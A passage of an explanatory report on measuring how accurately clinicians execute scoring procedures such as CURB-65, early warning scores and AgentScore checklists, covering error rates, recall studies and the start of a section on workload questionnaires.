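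Nuclear engineers also have doubts about the arithmetic. One NRC project reviewed the literature and interviewed developers of these methods to find out whether there is a sound basis for separating a base probability from its modifiers, and for the ways analysts combine several influences. The NRC also sets out its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, step by step. This method divides human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action and coordination between teams. An evaluator can use that list without the probabilities. For example, coordination covers a handover while the urea result is still pending, which the CURB-65 table leaves out.

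For a clinical score, the safest use of human reliability analysis is to rank the steps by risk of error, so that an evaluator knows to devote more test cases to the confusion item than to age. The analysis can't predict how many totals will be wrong on a particular ward.

### From single steps to a whole score

If each step i has an error probability pᵢ, and a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through all n steps without error is

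P(no error) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) = ∏(1 − pᵢ).

Small error rates add up quickly in this formula. It also works backwards, from the share of wrong results to an average error rate per step. In one ward study, 16.9% of the sets were wrong for a score that involved five lookups and four additions. If all nine steps are equally error-prone,

(1 − p)⁹ = 1 − 0.169 = 0.831, so p = 1 − 0.831^(1/9) ≈ 0.02,

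or about 2% per step. A four-item checklist with a single count at the end has five steps. At the same rate, it would go wrong in 1 − 0.98⁵ of cases, or about 10%.

For the same nine steps, the formula predicts that 0.9% of sets will be wrong using SPAR-H's published value of 0.001 for an action, 8.6% using THERP's 0.01 for simple arithmetic, and 16.6% using HEART's 0.02 for a routine task. HEART's near-perfect match is probably luck, because its value is meant for a whole task, not one lookup within it.

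The checklist's 10% figure also depends on how the analyst counts steps. The ward score's arithmetic was counted as four separate additions, but the checklist's was treated as a single count. If the analyst treats the checklist in the same way as the ward score, it has four lookups and three additions, and the predicted share of wrong totals rises to 13%. Dividing one score into finer steps can make the other look better, so analysts should fix the rule for counting steps before they compare two scores.

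A bigger weakness is the assumption that errors at different steps are independent, which almost never holds at the bedside. A tired or untrained nurse is more likely to make an error at each step, so errors cluster in some people's totals and on some shifts. A user who loses the running total may also lose their place in the list.

Items can share an input too. One checklist built by AgentScore, the method that uses a language model to propose items, estimates the risk of death in hospital for people with heart failure. It has six items and triggers at three points. These are three of its items:

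- bicarbonate divided by chloride below 0.2
- white cell count of 10 or more, with bicarbonate of 25 or less
- white cell count from 10 to 20

An invented patient with a bicarbonate of 20, a chloride of 105 and a white cell count of 15 meets all three and none of the others. If the doctor misreads the bicarbonate as 26, the patient loses two points and the total falls from 3 to 1. The product formula would count this one misreading as two separate mistakes, each with its own small probability.

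THERP includes a rough correction for dependence between steps. The analyst rates the dependence between two steps as zero, low, moderate, high or complete, and a formula then raises the chance of a second error after a first. If the basic error rate is 2%, low dependence raises it to 6.9%, moderate dependence to 16% and high dependence to 51%. The analyst must again use judgement to choose the level.

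How much a shorter checklist helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If all the wrong sets in the ward study came from something that happens once per patient, such as opening the wrong chart, cutting the score from nine steps to five would still leave it going wrong 16.9% of the time. With independent errors, the five-step version would go wrong about 10% of the time. The rate on a real ward probably lies between those two figures, if the error rates carry over at all, and only a test with users can show where.

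### Experiments with people running models by hand

Machine learning researchers have tested something close to execution because many of them, in the late 2010s, wanted models that people could understand. One proposed standard was simulatability, meaning that a person can work out a model's output from its input without a computer.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and paid each of them $3.50 to work through three models. One was a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Another was a logistic regression, for which participants multiplied each input by a decimal weight, added the results, put the total through a formula and answered yes if the result was 0.5 or more. The third was a small neural network, which repeats similar calculations over several layers. The inputs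 were two to five meaningless numbers, so that participants could not use outside knowledge.

The analysis covered the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had fully tried. Of these, 77% got the right answer from the tree, 64% from the logistic regression and 60% from the neural network. These figures overstate how many people followed the procedures correctly, because half of the correct answers were yes and a guess would be right half the time. If everyone who went wrong in the steps ended up guessing, only about 27% carried out the logistic regression correctly, compared with 54% for the tree.

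Participants then had to say what would happen if one input changed slightly. Only 46% got both questions right for the logistic regression, compared with 64% for the tree and 36% for the network.

Slack and colleagues also used a program to count the operations each model performed on each input. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32. The count predicted time better than it predicted mistakes. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network, but accuracy fell clearly only for the trees. The other two models covered a narrower range of counts, and some participants may not have understood the instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the number of operations affects accuracy less in those models.

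Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make rules harder for people to use. They used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules and look more like a clinical checklist than a regression does. Participants recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, again so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect their answers. Across six experiments, the researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition recurred.

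New concepts slowed people most, by about six seconds each. Each extra line of rules added roughly one second, and repeated conditions made no significant difference. Unexpectedly, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was spelled out within the rule. If that carries over to clinical scores, an item such as "shock", with its definition in a footnote, may take longer than an item that gives the blood pressure limits.

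None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that complexity is harmless. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, set no time limit, and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 recruits. Those who remained had already shown that they could do the task, and they could slow down when it got harder. A doctor with three minutes and a queue often can't, and may make mistakes instead. This is an inference from the design, and neither group tested it.

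In later work on language models, simulatability has a meaning further from bedside arithmetic. *Proto-lm* (2023) measured how many of a language model's outputs people could reproduce when shown explanations of them. Nobody could run a model of that size by hand, so the test measures whether an explanation lets a person predict the answer. The 2019 experiments remain the closer comparison for a score that nurses must add up themselves, although nobody took part in them as a clinician.

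### How AgentScore builds its checklists

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues presented AgentScore at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They limited its search to a form that they think people can run, instead of building a model first and then asking whether people can run it. AgentScore permits only unit-weighted checklists, with at most six items in the main experiments.

The difficulty is in finding good items. A useful item may be a ratio of two blood results or a fall over time, and such combinations are far too numerous to try in turn. For a typical task with 50 variables, the team estimates about 7.6 trillion candidate rules, which would take 24,000 years to test at a tenth of a second each. A language model narrows the search by suggesting rules that make medical sense. The method then works as follows:

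1. The language model receives a description of the task and summary statistics, but no individual patient's record. It proposes yes-or-no rules in a fixed format that allows thresholds, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short combinations.
2. An ordinary program tests each rule on patient data. The rule must reach an AUROC of at least 0.60 by itself, and must not flag almost the same patients as a rule already in the pool.
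3. A second language model agent rejects rules that make no clinical sense. It can't add or alter any.
4. A third agent picks a set of rules from the pool. The program measures how well the set predicts, the agent revises it over a number of rounds, and the program keeps the best version.
5. The program sets the threshold for action at the total that gives the highest value of sensitivity plus specificity.

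Much of the checklists' performance depends on the tests on data. When the team let a language model write checklists without these tests, the average AUROC across the eight tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

The filters check prediction and medical sense, but none measures how hard an item is to carry out. The test for overlap removes a rule only if it flags nearly the same patients with the outcome as another rule, so two cut-offs on one measurement can both remain. The cystic fibrosis checklist, for instance, kept limits of both 50% and 30% for lung function. A checklist for predicting who will need drugs to raise blood pressure includes heart rate divided by mean blood pressure, with a cut-off of 1.5. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues reply that software can compute such ratios when results come back. That is reasonable, but it gives up part of the claim that the checklist needs no computer.

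If the program has no reliable value for an item, it counts the item as not met. On a ward, a pending blood test would therefore score 0, making a missed alert more likely. The team simulated missing data by deleting measurements at random. With a quarter of them deleted, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for deaths in intensive care and from 0.60 to 0.58 for deaths from cystic fibrosis. An evaluator could extend the method by flipping each item at its estimated error rate, repeating this many times on past records, and recalculating sensitivity and specificity. The results would be only as reliable as the estimated error rates, but they would show which items' errors most reduce the score's accuracy.

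### The case against unequal weights

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues give a statistical reason for making every item worth one point, in addition to the concern about mental arithmetic under time pressure. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that models with equal weights often predict about as well as models with carefully fitted ones. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data used to fit them, so a designer who uses equal weights instead may lose little accuracy.

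Dawes's point is well established. The claim about arithmetic is plausible, but the team neither measured nor cited error rates for equal and unequal weights. Their table of 18 established scores also suggests they are wrong to say that widely adopted guidelines "almost universally" take the form of short additive checklists of yes-or-no conditions. In 12 of the scores, the maximum total is higher than the number of items, so at least one item must be worth more than one point. NEWS2, an early warning score, is listed with six items and a maximum of 20. Hospitals have evidently adopted many scores with unequal weights, whatever the rate of mistakes. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept that such weights suit settings where people have more time or software does the sums.

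The comparison with rival methods is meant to show that unit weights reduce accuracy only slightly. RiskSLIM and FasterRisk search for a short list of items with small whole-number weights. AutoScore ranks the variables, divides each into bands and gives points to every band. Optimal Checklists also produces one-point items, but only from a list of candidates prepared beforehand.

| Method | Form of score in this comparison | Average AUROC over eight tasks |
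|---|---|---|
| AutoScore | Points for bands of each variable, up to 100 in total | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | Up to six items worth 1 | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Up to six items worth +1 or −1 | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Up to six items worth +1 or −1 | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | Up to six items worth 1 | 0.62 |

The team restricted RiskSLIM and FasterRisk to weights of −1, 0 and +1 to make the comparison fair. This is a sound way to compare search methods of equal simplicity, but it prevented both methods from using the larger weights at issue here, so their lower scores don't measure the value of those weights. AutoScore kept its larger weights and did slightly better on average, though the order varied by task. It led by 0.84 to 0.79 in predicting acute kidney injury and trailed by 0.63 to 0.67 in predicting long stays in intensive care. AgentScore's lead over FasterRisk may come partly from having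 better items to choose from, since FasterRisk rose to 0.69 when it could choose from the rules that AgentScore had found.

### What the 18 clinicians were judging

Eighteen clinicians from six countries saw an AgentScore checklist beside a FasterRisk score for each of four tasks, without knowing which method had produced which. They found the checklist easier to apply in 71% of comparisons, thought it closer to the reasoning in guidelines in 85%, and would rather deploy it in 81%. Asked for an overall preference, 12 chose the checklist style, one chose FasterRisk and five chose neither.

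Nobody timed the participants, and the team says that the survey does not measure bedside performance. In their comments, clinicians objected to weights such as +3 and +5 in the FasterRisk scores, but the FasterRisk models in the accuracy comparison could use no weight larger than 1. The survey therefore seems to have shown participants a different version of FasterRisk from the one with the AUROC of 0.68. Telling participants to assume equal accuracy was a reasonable way to keep the question about usability, but the accuracy results do not establish that the scores they saw were equally accurate.

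The statistics also make the result look firmer than it is. The team treated 72 answers about ease of use as independent, although they came from 18 people who each answered four times. Only a third of the participants gave the same answer about ease for all four tasks, so the preference seems to depend on the particular score as well as on its weights. Clinicians were also fairly willing to use a score that needs arithmetic. Their willingness averaged 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.33 for a one-point checklist.

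A preference survey can show whether clinicians would be willing to try a score, and their comments can reveal confusing items. This is useful to know early because clinicians may not use a score they dislike. But ratings of ease may reflect speed more than accuracy. When Lage and colleagues asked participants how hard each set of rules was to use, the ratings largely followed the time people took, while accuracy showed no clear pattern. A checklist that clinicians call easier may therefore be quicker to use but lead to just as many mistakes. If each of the 18 clinicians had scored five invented patients with each version under time pressure, the team would have had 90 totals per version to check for errors.

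## Measuring errors of recall and calculation

A task analysis predicts where users will make mistakes, but an evaluator has to count real mistakes to know how often they happen. The evaluator asks people to carry out the procedure on real or invented patients, and each time records the inputs the user had, the points they gave each item, and the total they wrote down. If the form has room only for the total, the evaluator can tell that a score is wrong but not why.

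The evaluator then works out the correct points and total from the same inputs and classifies any differences from the user's record. An omission means the user left out an item or never worked out the score. A weighting error means the user gave an item the wrong points, and a summation error means the user added the points wrongly. The evaluator has to check the addition using the points the user wrote, because using the correct points would count one wrong weight as two mistakes. The evaluator also notes whether the recorded result is on the wrong side of the threshold for action.

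Suppose six doctors score the 65-year-old woman with pneumonia from the first example, whose correct CURB-65 total is 3. Doctor A gets everything right.

| Doctor | Points written (C, U, R, B, 65) | Total written | Mistake | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | None | None |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | Weighting | Missed alert |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | Summation | Missed alert |
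| D | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | Two weighting errors that cancel out | None |
| E | 0, blank, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Omission | None |
| F | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Summation | None |

Five of the six doctors made a mistake, three wrote down a wrong total, and two missed the alert. A study could therefore report the error rate as 83%, 50% or 33%. The missed alerts matter most to patients. The full list of mistakes is more useful for redesigning the form, since doctor D's two mistakes may not cancel out for the next patient.

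Recomputing the score does not check whether the inputs are correct. If a nurse guesses a breathing rate of 18 for a patient who is taking 30 breaths a minute, the recomputed score will match hers. To catch that error, a second observer has to measure the same patient within a few minutes.

### What doctors remember of the Ottawa Ankle Rules

Recall needs a separate test, because a scoring form lists the items. The best-known example concerns the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which tell doctors which ankle and foot injuries need an X-ray. The rules have five components. The doctor presses on the outer ankle bone, the inner ankle bone and two bones in the foot to check each for tenderness, then checks whether the patient can take four steps. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules' sensitivity as 99.4%, so a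 doctor who follows them exactly will very rarely miss a fracture.

Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues surveyed Canadian emergency physicians in 2003 for *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* (2004). Of 376 eligible doctors, 261 replied, and all but one of them knew the rules. About 90% said they used the rules always or most of the time when the rules applied. Respondents then had to pick out the five components from a list that also contained plausible false ones. Only 31% chose all five and nothing else.

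Doctors only had to recognise the items, which is easier than recalling them unaided, so in that respect 31% overstates how many could recall them. The marking was strict, however, since a single wrong tick counted as failure. An evaluator should count forgotten and invented items separately, because a doctor who forgets one of the tender points may miss a fracture, while one who adds a false criterion, such as swelling, orders some unnecessary X-rays.

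Asking doctors how well they remember a rule is a poor substitute for testing them. According to Kharel and colleagues, 89% of emergency physicians in the journal version of the Canadian survey said the rules were easy to remember.

Imperfect recall may still lead to the right decision. In *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians' Radiography Decisions*, Syrowatka (2012) analysed a survey in which Canadian emergency physicians decided whether invented patients needed X-rays. Their decisions agreed closely but not perfectly with the rules, and they gave most weight to the findings that the rules use. However, the written cases supplied those findings. A doctor who has forgotten that the rules include tenderness at a point on the inner side of the foot may not press there when examining a real patient.

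In *Management of Ankle Sprains in Urgent Care*, Alharbi and Al Musaad (2026) asked a similar question less successfully in a survey of 74 doctors in Riyadh, mostly in family medicine. Nearly all (95.9%) said they knew the rules, but only 56.8% chose tenderness of the outer ankle bone as a criterion for an X-ray. They interpret the difference as a gap between familiarity and knowledge. However, three of the four answer options were correct, and respondents were invited to select all that apply only on a different question. Another 32.4% chose the inner ankle bone, and the two groups add up to 66 of the 74 doctors, which is consistent with each doctor having ticked one box. If so, those who chose the inner ankle bone were also right, and the 56.8% does not measure memory.

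All-or-nothing marking can mislead. Kharel and colleagues describe a study of the Ottawa Knee Rules that used three short cases and two questions about the guideline. 2% of physicians got everything right, but 79% made one mistake. One hard or badly worded question could explain most of those single mistakes, so an evaluator should publish the results for each question.

Case notes avoid the problem of self-report, but they can suggest that a clinician used a procedure when they did not. For NEXUS, a set of criteria for neck imaging after an injury, Kharel and colleagues found that 7% of clinicians in one survey said they used it, while in three studies of case notes a median of 77% of records contained findings that suggested its use. The studies came from different countries, which may explain part of the difference. But a doctor who has never heard of NEXUS would also examine an injured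 neck and write down where it hurt. Notes are better evidence for scores that clinicians record as a number. For example, Patel and Kruger (2016), in *The use of the “CURB-65 score” by emergency room clinicians*, reviewed the notes of 83 patients with pneumonia at an English teaching hospital to see how often clinicians used the score. An evaluator can recompute a recorded total only if the notes also contain the inputs.

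### Errors on one surgical ward

The most detailed evidence on calculation comes from early warning scores. Nurses measure a patient's vital signs several times a day, look up the points for each reading on a chart, and add them up. A high total means they should call for help.

In *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) studied 200 patients on a surgical ward in Oxford. The ward had used its paper early warning chart for more than a year, and staff had taken a structured training course with annual updates. The chart scored heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, systolic blood pressure and oxygen saturation. An alert was due if any one sign scored 3 or the total reached 4.

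Research nurses copied the readings, the points and the totals from the paper charts into a database each weekday. After each patient went home, a research nurse who had not seen the first copy made a second one, and a third expert settled disagreements. This matters because staff had recorded some signs as marks on a graph, which a researcher could misread. The team then compared what staff had written with the correct scores for 16,795 sets of observations:

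| | Alert due | No alert due |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded an alert | 1,039 | 234 |
| Staff recorded no alert | 515 | 15,007 |
| Total | 1,554 | 15,241 |

Staff missed 515 of the 1,554 due alerts (33.1%). They recorded false alerts for only 1.5% of the sets that were not due an alert, but these made up 18.4% of recorded alerts because few sets were due one.

The overall error rate understates how often staff missed alerts. Of the 13,079 sets with all five readings and all five points filled in, 2,212 (16.9%) contained a mistake, and only 414 (3.2%) had a mistake that changed whether the score alerted. Yet staff missed 30.0% of the alerts due in these complete sets. The overall rate is low because most sets came from stable patients whose every reading scored zero, and these are easy to score correctly. Among sets that were due an alert, 46% contained a mistake, compared with 15% of the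 rest. Clifton and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals publish the shares of alerts missed and wrongly generated instead of a single error rate.

Incomplete sets were twice as likely as complete ones to be due an alert (15.1% against 7.6%), and staff missed a larger share of those alerts (38.8%). (The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the 38.8% and the 30.0% as shares of alerting scores that staff calculated correctly.) The true share missed in incomplete sets is probably higher, because the researchers could only score the signs that someone had written down. A fever that nobody measured could not count as a missed alert, and temperature was missing from 11.4% of all sets.

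Staff made mistakes most often when a patient's condition changed. The researchers looked for runs of at least three complete sets with the same total. Within runs of zeros, 3.0% of sets contained a mistake, compared with 55.3% (389 of 704) of the first sets after such a run. This comparison exaggerates the effect of change, because sets with abnormal readings are harder to score anyway. Within runs of a constant higher total, 27.8% of sets contained a mistake, so the error rate for patients with something to score roughly doubled when a run of zeros ended. Not all of the 389 sets were missed alerts, since a patient who goes from 0 to 1 is still well below the threshold. But staff got the first abnormal set wrong more often than right, perhaps because they expected another zero.

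These figures also undermine the estimate of about 2% per step calculated from this ward's overall error rate. The same calculation gives 0.3% per step in a run of zeros and 3.6% in a run of higher totals.

Night shifts had no more errors than day shifts, although each nurse looked after six or seven patients at night instead of four or five. Clifton and colleagues suggest that the ward was staffed well enough for nurses to manage the extra patients. Staff also knew they were taking part in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

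### Wrong points or wrong sums

Clifton and colleagues write that weighting and summation errors were equally common, and that most faulty sets contained both. Their definitions make this almost inevitable, because they counted a total as wrong if it differed from the fully correct total. A nurse who looked up one wrong value and then added correctly was recorded as making both errors.

Their counts give a better estimate. Of the 2,212 faulty sets, 2,114 had at least one wrong weight, so at most 98 (4%) had only a wrong total. In another 128 sets the weights were wrong but the total was right, presumably because two mistakes cancelled out, as they did for doctor D.

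Edwards, McKay and Van Leuvan (2010), in *Modified Early Warning Scores*, properly separated errors in assigning points from errors in adding them. They compared 9,672 totals from four wards in two hospitals with computer-calculated totals and found that 36% were wrong. Among the wrong totals, nurses had only assigned the wrong points in 70%, only added incorrectly in 20%, and done both in 10%. In both studies, looking up the points caused far more errors than adding them.

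This affects the case for unit-weighted checklists, which their designers defend partly because they avoid mental arithmetic. If these wards are typical, the larger benefit would come from giving each item a single cut-off instead of several bands on a chart. A checklist that requires a ratio of two blood results would lose some of that benefit, even if its total is easy to add up.

The mistakes also tend to make scores too low. Edwards and colleagues found that 86% of the wrong totals were too low, and in Oxford missed alerts outnumbered false ones by more than two to one. Normal readings score zero, so overlooking an abnormal reading can only lower the total. An evaluator who tests only whether the average error is zero wrongly assumes that mistakes in both directions balance.

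### Other wards, classrooms and charts

Credland, Dyson and Johnson (2018), in *What are the patterns of compliance with Early Warning Track and Trigger Tools*, reviewed seven studies from the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands. In one, by Kolic and colleagues, staff on an acute medical unit miscalculated the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) for 18.9% of 370 patients, and did so more often when the score was high. In another, by Odell, staff had recorded a score for 103 patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital, and 25 of those scores were wrong. Fifteen of the 25 would have triggered a clinical response if staff had calculated them correctly.

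The studies in the review date from 2016 or earlier, before NEWS2 replaced the original score. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for certain patients with long-term breathing problems, so users must also choose the right scale, and the older error rates don't include mistakes in that choice.

Many researchers have tested early warning scores away from patients, where they can control the cases. *Improving accuracy and efficiency of early warning scores in acute care* (2009) followed 26 nurses from two surgical assessment wards through three exercises with ten written cases each:

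| Exercise | Correct scores | Mean time per score |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom, pen and paper | 58% | 37.9 seconds |
| Classroom, handheld computer | 96% | 35.1 seconds |
| Ward, handheld computer, four weeks after its introduction | 88% | 24.0 seconds |

The share of wrong scores with the same device tripled from 4% to 12% when the exercise moved to the ward. The nurses had had four weeks of practice by then and worked a third faster, so the mistakes may come from haste as much as from the surroundings. The study didn't test paper scoring on the ward, so an evaluator can't assume that the paper error rate would also have tripled.

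Nurses with pen and paper got 42% of scores wrong in a quiet classroom, while staff on the Oxford ward got only 17% wrong. The mix of cases probably explains much of the difference, because written cases tend to describe ill patients, while most patients on a ward are stable. Among the Oxford sets that were due an alert, the error rate was 46%, close to the classroom figure. Error rates are therefore comparable only if the patients are about equally ill.

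Simulation can also expose failures earlier in the procedure. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review, describes a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses worked out the Modified Early Warning Score correctly. The score requires the patient's breathing rate, which 53% of the trained nurses had measured, compared with 25% of those without training. Nearly half of the trained nurses therefore could not have worked out the score correctly from their own measurements. A written exercise that supplied the breathing rate would not have revealed this problem.

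There is less evidence on how a score's complexity affects errors. Clifton and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of early warning systems in which simpler scores produced fewer errors, but add that a simpler score is an improvement only if it detects deterioration equally well. They also cite work showing that better chart design can reduce reading mistakes, so some of the errors in any study come from the chart rather than the score.

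SAPS II is a complex intensive care score, with 17 variables and widely varying points. *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients* reports that nurses' totals were too high for patients with low scores and too low for patients with high ones. Blood pressure and heart rate caused the most errors, although they are among the most familiar measurements in medicine. According to the study, this is because both have several bands and can be abnormal in either direction. This pattern of errors makes patients look more alike than they are, and an average error near zero would hide it.

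### How many cases a test needs

The number of due alerts sets the precision of a test, and on a ward they are scarce. In Oxford, 9% of sets were due an alert. If staff miss about 30% of due alerts, an evaluator who wants to know that share to within five percentage points either way (with 95% confidence) needs

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323 due alerts,

or about 3,500 sets of observations on a ward like that one. The real requirement is larger, because sets from the same patient or the same nurse resemble each other. The 200 patients in Oxford contributed an average of 84 sets each, and the chi-squared tests in the paper treat all of them as unrelated. Its p-values are therefore too small, though differences as large as 3.0% against 55.3% would survive any correction.

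With invented patients, the evaluator can include as many due alerts as the participants have time for. Patients whose correct total is exactly at the threshold are useful for finding mistakes, but for them every lost point becomes a missed alert. Including too many will therefore make the share of missed alerts higher than on a ward where some patients are well above the threshold. The evaluator can correct for this by measuring the share of missed alerts separately at each correct total, then weighting the results by how common each total is in the hospital's records.

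### Calculating accuracy as executed

An evaluator can use these error rates to estimate how accurate the procedure is when clinicians carry it out, without waiting for new patient outcomes. Let Se and Sp be the procedure's sensitivity and specificity on past records, m the share of due alerts that users miss, and f the share of results that should not trigger an alert but do.

Among patients who have the outcome, the correct result is an alert for a share Se, and users record all but a share m of those alerts. For the remaining 1 − Se, the score gives no alert when a user applies it correctly, but users wrongly record one for a share f. Adding the two groups gives

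sensitivity as executed = Se(1 − m) + (1 − Se)f.

The same reasoning for patients without the outcome gives

specificity as executed = Sp(1 − f) + (1 − Sp)m.

In the earlier example, doctors forgot the pneumonia score for one patient in five. Here m is 0.2 and f is 0, and the formulas give 64% and 76%, the same results as counting patients.

With the Oxford ward's rates instead (m = 0.331 and f = 0.015), sensitivity falls from 80% to 54%, so staff would flag 54 of the 100 patients who die instead of 80. Specificity rises from 70% to 79%. These figures are only illustrative, because a pneumonia score is not a vital signs chart and m depends on how many patients have totals close to the threshold.

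Adding the two formulas and subtracting 1 shows that errors of execution multiply Youden's index by 1 − m − f. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. With the Oxford rates, the multiplier is 0.65, and the pneumonia score's index falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The score loses about a third of its ability to separate patients who will die from those who will survive, even though its specificity rises.

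The formulas assume that errors are unrelated to the outcome once the correct result is known, so among patients who are due an alert, staff must be equally likely to miss those who later die and those who survive. This assumption could fail in either direction. The sickest patients often have totals far above the threshold, so a one-point error would not cancel their alerts, and the formula would make execution look worse than it is. But Kolic and colleagues found more mistakes at high scores, and if those mistakes are large enough to cancel alerts, the formula would make execution look better than it is.

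### Mistakes or clinical judgement

The Oxford data allow a partial test of the assumption, because Clifton and colleagues recorded what happened in each patient's next set of observations. If errors were unrelated to what came next, staff would miss the same share of alerts whether or not the next set was also due one. Their counts for complete sets show otherwise:

| Correct result now | Mistake | Next set due an alert | Next set not due an alert |
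|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Missed alert | 78 of 462 (17%) | 218 of 530 (41%) |
| No alert | False alert | 17 of 566 (3.0%) | 99 of 11,363 (0.9%) |

Staff missed far fewer alerts for patients who stayed unwell than for patients who were about to improve. They also raised false alerts more often for patients who were about to get worse.

An alert in the next set can serve as the outcome to show how much this matters. Correctly calculated scores would have predicted such an alert with a sensitivity of 44.9% and a specificity of 95.5%. From the average error rates, the formulas predict a sensitivity of 32.1% and a specificity of 95.9% for the scores that staff recorded. Those scores actually had a sensitivity of 39.0% and a specificity of 96.5%, so the loss of sensitivity was less than half of what the formulas predicted.

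Clifton and colleagues conclude that staff detected both deterioration and improvement before the score showed either. A nurse may see that a patient with a fast pulse has just walked back from the bathroom, and write down a lower score than the chart requires. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* makes this plausible. In its focus groups at six Danish hospitals, nurses talked about combining the score with their "clinical gaze" and were frustrated by how inflexible the score was.

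Clifton and colleagues calculate that if the mistakes that matched the next set were good judgements, the share of missed alerts in complete sets would fall from 30.0% to 8.0%. The 8.0% is too low because they remove the 218 misses that preceded an improvement but keep all 994 due alerts in the denominator, including those for patients who improved. Among patients whose next set was also due an alert, staff missed 17% of due alerts.

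The same pattern could arise from ordinary mistakes. A one-point error causes a missed alert only when the correct total is at the threshold, and a patient at 4 is more likely to drop below it by the next set of observations than a patient at 8. Missed alerts would then come before improvements even if staff could not foresee them. False alerts would likewise tend to involve patients just under the threshold, who need a smaller rise to reach it than the many patients at zero.

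One comparison supports this explanation. Of the sets that contained a mistake but correctly gave no alert, 7.2% came before a set that should have given one, compared with 4.2% of sets with neither a mistake nor an alert. Staff had raised no alarm in either group, so the difference probably arises because mistakes occur mostly in patients with abnormal readings. The figure after false alerts was 14.7%, still about twice the 7.2%, but it rests on only 17 sets.

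Timing could have the same effect. Wong, Bonnici and colleagues (2015), in *SEND*, explain that UK hospitals use the score to decide how often to repeat the observations. A nurse should come back sooner after a recorded alert than after a missed one, so the patient has had less time to recover and the readings are more likely to still be abnormal.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and how much each contributes can't be determined from the published counts. A better analysis would compare missed and recorded alerts that had the same correct total and a similar wait until the next set. If the missed alerts were still followed by improvement more often, staff must have known something the score did not include. An evaluator could also ask nurses about a sample of wrong totals soon after they write them, while they may still remember whether they meant to depart from the chart.

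Recording a wrong number is risky even when it expresses a nurse's genuine judgement, because the next doctor to read the chart will assume that a 3 was calculated by the chart's rules. A normal score a few hours later doesn't prove that the patient did not need a doctor in the meantime. Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 nurses at a UK hospital for *Critical Points of Risk*. They count senior nurses' habit of managing deteriorating patients themselves among the dangers in the use of NEWS. They also found that registered nurses delegate taking vital signs to unregistered staff, whose errors are less likely to reflect clinical experience.

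Clifton and colleagues suggest giving clinicians' concern its own points in the total. Their ward's chart already had a box for concern, but it added nothing to the score. With points for concern, a nurse could raise the alarm without falsifying the total, and the score would still reflect that concern in hospitals where software does the adding. These points would not help a nurse who thinks the score is too high, so the form would also need a place to record a reason for not acting on an alert.

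When patient outcomes are available, it is safest for an evaluator to calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from the recorded results, because this makes no assumption about why staff went wrong. The formulas are useful before outcomes are available, when the error rates come from a simulation and the accuracy comes from past records. The evaluator can then try different error rates for patients with and without the outcome. In the pneumonia example, the average rates for complete sets in Oxford give a sensitivity of 56%. If, among patients who die, staff instead missed 17% of due alerts and gave false alerts to 3% of those not due one, the sensitivity would be 67%.

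## Measuring cognitive load

Two forms for the same score can lead to the same number of errors but take different amounts of attention. Suppose doctors get 5% of CURB-65 totals wrong with either form, but one leaves them enough attention to notice that the patient has become drowsy, while the other takes all of it. Error counts don't show this difference, although doctors will probably make more mistakes with the second form once the department gets busy.

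Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, gives much the same reason for measuring load as well as performance: people may do well at a difficult task only under unacceptable strain. Load can also be high when a task looks easy. For example, boredom makes it hard to keep paying attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

Researchers don't agree on how to define cognitive load, which human factors researchers tend to call mental workload. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that counted 68 definitions of mental workload. When they gave the same people two workload questionnaires after the same task, the scores were only weakly correlated (0.23). An evaluator should therefore name the instrument used and not compare its scores with those from a different one.

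### The NASA Task Load Index

The most widely used measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s for aviation. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland describe the 16 experiments behind it, in which people rated ten possible sources of load. The final version has six scales, each a line that the user marks after finishing the task to give a rating from 0 to 100.

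In this invented example, a doctor has just scored several patients against the clock:

| Scale | What the doctor rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
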